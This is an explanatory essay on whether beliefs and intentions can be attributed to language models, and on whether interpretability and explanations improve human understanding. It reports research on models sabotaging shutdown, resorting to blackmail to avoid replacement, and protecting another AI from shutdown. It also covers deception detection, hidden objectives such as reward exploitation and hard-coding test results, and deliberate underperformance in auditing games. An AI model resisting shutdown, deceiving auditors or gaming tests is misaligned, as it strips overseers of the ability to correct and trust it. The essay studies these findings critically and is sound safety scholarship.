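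Bridewell describes how mental words could mislead. When people say they intend to do something, we expect them to remember the plan, to know when they are carrying it out, and to find another way if something blocks it. We would expect a robot with intentions to look for another route or ask for help when it reached a door it couldn't open. A program may have "intentions" in a technical sense and do none of this. However, Bridewell's evidence is about how people understand one another's intentions, and he doesn't measure how well people predict machines.

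Users do make mistakes of this general kind. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which users misjudged the abilities of language models and took fluent answers as a sign of understanding. But mental language may not have caused these mistakes. Someone who thought of a model purely as software could also overestimate it after reading twenty good answers in a row.

In a test closer to practical use, Colombatto and colleagues measured whether people took advice they believed came from ChatGPT. Each participant answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw the advice and could change their mind. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58 percent of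 the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, and those who credited it with more experience switched slightly less often. Participants who gave higher ratings for consciousness also said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more (−0.10). People's stated trust in a machine can therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. The experiment could not show whether any of these attitudes led to better decisions, because the advice was no better than the participants' own guesses and their accuracy hardly changed.

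Marchesi and colleagues recorded which explanation people preferred, and Colombatto and colleagues recorded whose answer people accepted. Neither group compared people's predictions about a machine with what it did next. Abubshait and Wykowska asked participants how well they could predict iCub, but participants may have been confident and wrong. These studies leave open whether mental descriptions help users predict a system or mislead them.

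In a direct test, researchers would show two groups the same exchanges with a chatbot. One group would read a description of what the chatbot knows and wants, and the other would read a description of its tokens and training. Both groups would then predict the chatbot's answers to new prompts. The prompts would need to include some for which the descriptions suggest different answers, such as a request to count the letters in a long word. The researchers would also need to score each kind of prompt separately, because a description might improve predictions about advice but worsen those about spelling, and an average could hide both effects.

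## Do language models have beliefs stable enough to explain what they do?

Attributing a belief to a chatbot helps predict its next answer only if the belief lasts until then. Dennett's intentional stance assumes that beliefs last in this way. Once we know that a mouse has seen a cat at the left-hand hole, we expect it to avoid that hole whether it is looking for cheese or for somewhere to sleep. A language model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in the next, so it's less clear what to expect.

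### A watch and a chatbot

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) does not object to everyday remarks such as "my watch doesn't realise we're on daylight saving time". They are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. It is harder to keep such talk figurative with language models. Telling a model to "think step by step" improves its answers to reasoning problems, which makes it tempting to credit the model with other human mental capacities.

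In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She asks BOT, a simple chatbot, the same question and gets the same answer. She might reasonably say that both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she already knows, and means to tell her something. He could also check his answer on a map or with someone else. BOT is a language model inside a program that manages the conversation's turns. The program adds Alice's question to the end of a short script in which a person questions a knowledgeable AI, and the model continues the script.

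Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next token, from the whole system built around it. He argues that even if the model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", this differs from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing any fact about twinkling. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. The whole system is a better candidate for having beliefs, but his example system, BOT, still falls short because it can't compare what it says with the world or with what other speakers say.

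The nursery rhyme shows that a system can predict words without having a belief about any fact, but not that every system that predicts words lacks beliefs. Haiku answered the question about Dallas through an intermediate step, the state of Texas, so it was using more than which words usually follow others. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs about the world, and that developers usually reward true answers in later training.

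In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) follows Wittgenstein in asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and makes no claim about what beliefs ultimately are. He rejects some readers' interpretation of him as saying that a chatbot is nothing more than a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He suggests that the word originally applied to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, which a chatbot limited to text can't do. The word needs fewer caveats for a system that can also take in images, fewer still for one that can retrieve web pages or run code, and fewest for one that controls a robot with a camera.

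By this standard, many of today's chatbots are closer to having beliefs than BOT was, because they can search the web and correct themselves. But these abilities don't guarantee stable beliefs, because a chatbot may look something up in one conversation and have no record of it in the next.

### The model and the character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds distinguish the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure for picking tokens and the user interface, from the characters it can produce. On this account, the chatbot itself has no beliefs or goals, but a character can appear to have them to the extent that the chatbot plays it convincingly. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan recommends this reframing because it lets people keep using everyday psychology, which works well for guiding models, without making a philosophical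 error.

The role-play account explains some contradictions. If a user asks a model to write as a Victorian doctor and then as a modern one, it will give incompatible advice about fevers, but that is no reason to think it has changed its mind. To predict the advice, the user has to know which doctor the model is playing.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a model to an accomplished actor. An actor who plays an autocrat may have his character lock up dissidents, but this is no evidence of what he himself wants or how he will behave outside the theatre. The comparison is a useful warning against inferring a model's intentions from one scenario. It is less helpful for finding the model's real intentions, because an actor has a self apart from his roles. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* denies that a chatbot has one, and calls it "role-play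 all the way down". Yet a threat that a model writes in character still frightens the person who receives it, and the paper concedes that when a chatbot can send emails, the difference between playing a character who acts for itself and really acting for itself starts to look "a little moot".

A reader commenting on the Substack newsletter pauldfr suggests that people talk of role-play because they mistakenly look for one set of beliefs belonging to the whole model. He would treat each conversation as involving a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a similar view in the Simons Foundation's abstract of his talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Chalmers holds that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and that these entities have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they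 are beliefs in a deeper sense.

These views disagree about whether anyone really has the beliefs, but they all attach the beliefs to something smaller than the model. That agreement is enough for prediction, and it lets us ask a better question, which is how long the beliefs must stay stable for a given purpose. A person talking to a chatbot needs its apparent beliefs to stay stable during the conversation, while a researcher who uses what a model said yesterday to interpret what it does today needs them to persist from one day to the next.

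### Telling a lie from a changed belief

Researchers who try to detect deception need beliefs to carry over in this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers what is needed to test a device that warns when an AI system is deceiving someone. Testers would need examples that they could confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, so labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. The paper adopts Dennett's predictive account of belief as a working definition.

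Something can mislead others without having any view about what they think. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably has a habit and no view about what the owner thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably also has a habit and no view about what Alice thinks.

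Even a false statement about something as simple as the speaker's name can be hard to classify. Hoping to produce a clear case of lying, the researchers gave Gemini, Google's model, a system prompt (the text a developer places before the conversation) that identified it as Qwen, another company's model. When asked, Gemini said it was Qwen, but at least three combinations of belief and goal fit that answer.

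| What Gemini believes | What Gemini wants | What it should do when told to stop playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| It is Gemini | To play the part in the prompt | Say that it is Gemini |
| It is Gemini | To mislead the user | Go on claiming to be Qwen |
| It is Qwen | To answer honestly | Go on claiming to be Qwen |

It was very difficult to get Gemini to stop calling itself Qwen, although strong evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. But Gemini gave up other roles easily. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President. After scenarios like this, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity when told it could stop role-playing and asked about itself. It also gave up the Qwen identity easily when the prompt was changed to "Pretend you are Qwen", which is evidence against the idea that it was just obeying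 its system prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

The experiment is good evidence against the explanation in the first row of the table. It is weaker evidence against the second, since a determined liar would also stick to its story under questioning, and might also give in when the evidence became overwhelming. The main reason to prefer the third is that nothing in the prompt gave Gemini a motive to mislead anyone.

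Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess an animal's goals, such as food or escape, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, both goals and beliefs are uncertain, so different combinations of the two could explain the same behavior. People's actions can also contradict their words, as when someone says the ice is safe but walks around the pond. A chatbot that only produces text gives us only more statements to compare with the first, so the researchers think that systems that take actions, such as coding agents, may be better subjects. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can also help. If it contains a plan to deceive, we can usually label the answer as deceptive. But models do not always write down what drives their answers, and a detector tested only on cases with written plans may miss deception without one.

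Smith and colleagues describe model beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. The Qwen case is an odd example of this instability, though, because developers normally use system prompts to tell a model true things about its situation, and Gemini had little else in the conversation to go on. Dennett's rules require a special explanation for a false belief, and the false prompt provides one. Still, few adults would change their minds about who they are after reading one sentence, as Gemini did.

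Chalmers proposes treating each subject separately. On many questions models consistently give the correct answer, which suggests a true belief. Where they consistently give the same wrong answer, they seem to have a false one. Where the answer depends on the phrasing, he suggests they are in what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", a state people can be in too. This seems right, and it means that whether a model has beliefs depends on the subject. Someone can safely plan around a chatbot's belief that Paris is the capital of France, but it would be a serious mistake to plan around its opinion of itself.

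### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with being shut down. The models were solving a series of maths problems when a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, and several other models did so less often. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raised the possibility of a new "survival drive". Palisade's researchers had listed survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible explanations, but thought neither could fully explain the results.

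*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether a model resists shutdown because it wants to survive or because its instructions conflict. A model has conflicting instructions if it is told to finish its problems and then told it will be shut down before it can submit the answers. If the conflict causes the resistance, clearer instructions should remove it. If the model wants to survive, clearer instructions should have less effect, and raising the threat should bring the resistance back. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

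| Instructions and situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| As above, with a warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
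| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and its reason to resist should have been the same whether or not the maths was finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with each of the two clarified instructions and in the version with no conflict.

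The strict measure makes the 7 percent look more alarming than it was. A model that tried to save its answers, or looked around before complying, counted as resisting. The step from 84 to 100 percent also came from two changes at once, because the team had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Clearer priorities may therefore deserve only part of the credit. Nor does a perfect score prove that resistance has gone. If the model resisted in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no case in 1,000 would be

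(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5 percent when p is 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with resistance in up to roughly three runs in a thousand, and the team says that more runs or a different environment might bring some out.

Palisade's own follow-up is harder to explain away. One of its prompts told the models that they must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Although that leaves little ambiguity, Live Science reports that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered, and that Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 percent under the stricter prompting. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than the team's own wording. The team takes this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, and so as evidence against a robust drive to survive.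 That is a fair inference about Gemini, but if two clear instructions have different effects, unclear instructions cannot be the whole cause.

Gemini's interpretation of the situation may have contributed to its non-compliance. In a third of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, its written reasoning after the shutdown message raised the possibility that the message was part of the real puzzle. The same was true of 89 percent of the much smaller number of non-compliant runs that remained after the advance warning was added. In the discussion below *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a commenter objects that the warning was clear enough, since a person taking a maths quiz who knows she must let anyone who asks take her pen would not hide it. One of the investigators replies that an escape room is a better analogy. Someone who has just found the key, and hears a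 voice say that picking it up will end the game, may well assume that the game is about getting around the voice.

Both sides are taking the intentional stance. "It wanted to survive" and "it wanted to finish the maths and thought the shutdown was a puzzle" both explain the behaviour by beliefs and goals, but different ones. The experiments could favour the second explanation because the two predict different behaviour when the wording changes, just as moving the target distinguished a goal from a habit in the invented field.

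Another participant in the discussion thinks the danger doesn't depend on a stable wish to survive. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model could work this out in each conversation from whatever goal the user had given it. Observers would then see consistent resistance to being switched off, even if the model's goal changed from one conversation to the next. A defender of the DeepMind reading accepts that the model may have reasoned like this about its maths problems, but finds this much less worrying than a goal the model brings to every conversation, because a user can add a rule that overrides a goal set by the prompt. The two disagree about how well such rules will hold as models become more capable, which this experiment cannot show.

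Conflicting instructions explain other experiments less well. The same discussion cites an Anthropic study in which most models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement even without an explicit goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a finding by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had a history of good relations. Song, one of the researchers, says the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Self-preservation would not explain this behaviour either, since the model was protecting something else. The relationship came from the scenario, so role-play remains a possible explanation.

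### The chimpanzee comparison

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that much research of this kind repeats mistakes made in the 1960s and 1970s, when several teams tried to teach apes human language. Researchers collected anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unwittingly prompting him. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange, and he might just have been making signs until he got one.

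Critics say that much of the research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want a system to have, relies on anecdotes, lacks proper controls, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in mental language that the results don't support. In the best-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing for the model. In a study of models that deliberately underperform, the researchers had told the models to do so, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

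The complaint about theory applies to the shutdown tests. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between them. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model wavering between solving problems and shutting down is formally the same case, presented in a more menacing story.

This is a strong criticism of Palisade's first experiment, and the DeepMind results largely support it. But a model that interferes with a shutdown has found and carried out steps that nobody mentioned, whereas naming the wrong dessert only involves choosing between two answers. Interfering therefore takes some competence at pursuing a goal, even if the goal came from the user. The explanation that the model was only following an instruction may be simpler, but it isn't reassuring, because the harm is the same whichever explanation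 is right.

Researchers also cannot avoid mental language altogether. Smith and colleagues think it may be promising to measure only behaviour, such as how often a model's statements are false. But this would no longer be a test for deception, because deceiving someone means trying to change what they believe. Investigators of real incidents face the same difficulty. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company seemed to want mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Such a claim needs the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They do not say that such claims are always wrong, and they accept that models could come to scheme. They also credit some studies with good controls and with publishing their analysis plans in advance.

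Their objection to the word "pretending" is less convincing. They argue that pretence requires an identity of one's own, which a model that can play any role lacks. If beliefs belong to the conversation, as Chalmers and the Substack commenter hold, a character may have enough of an identity to pretend while the conversation lasts. In the Qwen experiment, "pretend you are Qwen" and "you are Qwen" had different effects on Gemini, so the distinction is of some use in predicting what a model will do.

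### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers proposes to settle questions about a model's beliefs and goals by finding them in its internal workings, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it, wanting it or thinking it 50 percent likely. Researchers would have to identify both, which takes more than finding the concepts active in a network. The concepts "harm" and "humans" would be active in a system that aimed to harm people and in one that aimed not to. Even when the proposition is known, the attitude can remain unclear. A model that represents members of some group being refused loans may believe that this often happens or may have it as a goal.

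The practical aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant beliefs and goals. Two invented examples show how such a log could have helped with the shutdown experiments.

| A model that wants to finish | A model that wants to stay on |
|---|---|
| Goal: submit all the answers | Goal: keep running |
| Judgement (80% sure): the shutdown notice is part of the puzzle | Judgement (80% sure): the next request will switch me off |
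| Goal: put off the next request | Goal: put off the next request |

Both models would do the same thing, so an observer with only the original transcript could not tell them apart. The DeepMind team had to change the instructions and infer the goal from what happened. With a reliable log, an observer could identify the goal from a single run.

To identify a model's beliefs from its internal states, researchers would need to know everything relevant about its computation, which they nearly do for models whose weights they hold. They would also need a theory of what makes an internal state a particular belief, such as the belief that it is hot, rather than another belief or none. Existing theories use evidence about what the state reliably occurs with and what it causes. An experiment with the board game Othello combined both kinds of evidence. Researchers trained a network to play, then trained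 a small program to read from the network's activity whether the piece on a given square was black or white. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

The method works for Othello because researchers can check the results against the board. For most of what a chatbot might believe, they have nothing comparable to check against. They also have to test for each proposition separately, so they will not find a belief they hadn't thought of. The features that Anthropic extracts from its models are better for finding things researchers didn't expect, but they mostly correspond to single concepts and do not show how the concepts combine. None of these methods yet finds goals reliably. A chain of thought is already in sentences, including sentences about goals, but it can be false, as Haiku's account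 of carrying the 1 was. Cappelen and Dever argued that the meaning of a state may also depend on the world outside the network, in which case producing a log would require facts about that world too. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

Looking inside a model can also show how unstable a belief is. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. The change had produced only part of what we normally mean by a belief, and someone who tested only the travel advice would have overestimated how far the change reached.

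Chalmers's proposal combines the two stances. Researchers would use the design stance to examine a system's parts, activity and causes, and then report what it believes and wants, as the intentional stance does. The technician who read the chess computer's faulty memory did this on a small scale. Chalmers contrasts his approach with Dennett's, which he groups with attempts to work out people's beliefs from behaviour alone. His model is a problem posed by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how one could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. For an AI system, researchers would start from the computational facts. Chalmers thinks the resulting explanations can give reasons and reveal generalisations that a list of computations would miss, but he does not expect them to replace algorithmic explanations, which often predict better.

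A system could, however, have a goal that no part of it represents. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have no component for them, because each one results separately from its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in exactly this way. But if some goals were like this, a thought log built from a model's parts would omit them, and researchers would still have to vary the situation, as the DeepMind team did, to find out what the model was pursuing.

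## Does seeing inside a system improve understanding?

Chalmers's thought log would show researchers what a system believes and wants, on the assumption that seeing this helps people understand the system better. Whether it does depends on their purpose. A user may want to predict a system's outputs or know when to rely on them, while an engineer may want to find its faults. In experiments on each of these aims, seeing inside the system helped much more with some than with others.

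### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the results. One version of the model had two inputs and used the formula

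price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

The other version had eight inputs, including the distance to the subway. The two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups had to come mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model to help them. After ten practice apartments, they priced twelve more. Those with a model first guessed the model's prediction for each apartment, then saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

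| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How well people guessed the model's price | Best with the visible two-input formula |
| How closely they followed it on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one |
| How far they corrected its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms | Less when the formula was visible |

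Seeing a simple formula clearly helped people predict the model's outputs, but it did not help them decide when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's prices. People who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in it, but their own estimates were no closer to its prices.

The last row of the table is surprising. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so two extra bathrooms raise the price of a 726-square-foot apartment by $700,000, almost as much as doubling its size would. People who could see the formula could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it.

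A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results. In the third, participants priced all the apartments before they heard about any model, and those who later saw the formula did no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when they got no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among participants who were warned.

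Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartments. They also considered whether people who had just guessed the model's price accurately were reluctant to move away from that guess. But the disadvantage also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's price, so this reluctance cannot be the whole explanation.

The researchers had found the model's fault by reading its formula. They noticed the large sum it added per bathroom and chose the odd apartments to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. So the formula was useful for finding a mistake, even though it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. The participants were laypeople using a very simple model, so a radiologist or an engineer might do better, but designers can't assume that showing users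 more of a system will help them catch its errors.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Chatbot users often get an explanation in words rather than a formula. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users don't normally see. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

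| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but readers learned very little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model was right in 39 percent.

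For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The added length apparently raised confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones.

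Conveying the model's own probability would have helped people more than the extra paragraphs did. When the wording matched that probability, so that "I am not sure" went with a low one, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found this afterwards by selecting the ratings where the wording happened to match, and did not test it on new participants. The models are also old now. Still, the result suggests that people can get better at knowing when to rely on a system without learning how it works, since reading "I am not sure" teaches them nothing about how the model arrived at its answer.

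Studies disagree about whether explanations of an AI system's output make people rely on it too much. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes results on both sides. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards and that is not meant to reproduce the model's computation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the result. Vered and co-authors (2023) found that post-hoc explanations did not reduce people's uncritical acceptance of automated advice and sometimes increased it. Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. An earlier study found that people could report about as much trust when given empty explanations, which gave no real reason for a recommendation, as when given genuine ones.

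The most encouraging result involves people with relevant expertise. In a 2024 study by Senoner and co-authors, radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black-box system alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A radiologist can recognise the mistake when the map highlights a rib's shadow, whereas most of Steyvers's participants knew too little about the questions to check an explanation.

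Hatherley and colleagues also recommend ways to slow users down, such as making them wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the system's. The third apartment experiment gives some support to recording a judgement first, because seeing the formula did not mislead people who had already priced the apartments.

### Searching for behaviour that a model hides

Researchers who audit a model have more time than its users, and they are looking for faults. They also have a special reason to look inside it, because a model that deceives its testers could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, argues that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against such a model.

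To test whether looking inside a model helps, researchers deliberately give it a fault and ask someone else to find it. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the objective. Four teams are too few to show which methods led to the discovery, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

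Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit many times. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, which made 56 models. The training used either documents describing the behaviour or sample conversations, each with weaker or stronger training against confessing. The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

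| What the auditor had | Audits in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second AI model that tried out many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushed the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool made things worse because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Other internal tools did better on some models. On the easiest group, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with stronger training against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

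One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. By chatting with the model, the auditor discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a list of the features active inside the model, some of which concerned AI governance, it succeeded in 8, and with either of two of the tools that tried many prompts, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The list of its active features included some for competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Someone who looks inside a system still has to think of a hypothesis that would explain what they see, and a more capable auditor might have thought of the right one.

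The comparison also put the internal tools at a greater disadvantage than the percentages suggest. Several of them recorded the model's internal states only while it processed 50 general questions. A model that favours Anthropic's researchers may show nothing unusual internally until one of them appears, and none of the internal tools helped expose that model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found something similar with models they had trained to keep a secret. Methods that used only inputs and outputs worked best overall. Internal methods usually helped too, but less, partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, which leaves little to find inside. Researchers who use internal methods therefore still have to put the model in a situation where it uses what they are looking for.

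In an audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, methods that examined models' internal states looked more promising than methods based on behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors classified only one correctly, because they missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged the other three. When the rules later allowed them to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. Programs that checked the models' internal states for signs of deception correctly identified one of the underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

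False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models hide something, and that an internal test flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 models that hide something and 990 that do not, so only one flagged model in twelve is guilty:

90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.083

A positive result on such a test would justify investigating a model further, but it would be weak evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove the underperformance than to detect it. A little training on the task restored the full abilities of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

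A developer can therefore fix a fault without understanding it, or even being certain it existed. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, from a "pragmatic" kind that aims at particular safety tasks. Audits measure success at the pragmatic kind. An explanation as detailed as the one for Haiku's addition counts in an audit only if it also exposes the fault, and on present evidence a varied set of prompts often exposes the fault sooner. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

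### Can a false account give understanding?

The philosopher Andrés Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that understanding does not require a wholly true account. His example is a subway map, which misstates distances and tunnel positions but helps passengers understand the network better than an accurate survey would. An engineer can likewise understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newton's physics, although the theory is strictly false. In the philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this standard for an opaque neural network, so researchers should aim for understanding instead.

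Páez says a simple model such as a decision tree can help people understand a network that it only approximates. He says the model must be as faithful as possible to the network, and its intended users must be able to follow it and know where it stops being accurate.

Critics of post-hoc explanations think that this kind of approximation misleads people. Hatherley and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues such explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that completely matched the original model would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. Other critics call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they give reassuring reasons that may have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. In one study, explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained models, which had learned nothing to explain.

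An invented example shows how far Rudin's argument reaches. Suppose that a hidden model prices apartments by a rule under which bathrooms count only up to the number of bedrooms:

price = $350,000 × (bathrooms or bedrooms, whichever is fewer) + $1,000 × square feet

A post-hoc method starts with a three-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment, slightly changes one input at a time, and records how the price changes. The results show that each bathroom adds $350,000, each square foot adds $1,000, and bedrooms make no difference.

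| Apartment | Price according to the explanation | Model's actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bedrooms, 1 bathroom, 1,200 sq ft | $1,550,000 | $1,550,000 |
| 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 1,200 sq ft | $1,900,000 | $1,900,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,776,000 | $1,076,000 |

The explanation differs from the model, as Rudin says it must, but it correctly predicts what the model would do if the owner added a second bathroom. It would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the model takes bedrooms into account, and nothing in it shows where it stops being reliable. Passengers know that a subway map distorts distances, and they can check on every journey whether it has the stations in the right order. A doctor looking at a saliency map usually has no such way to check whether it matches what the network did.

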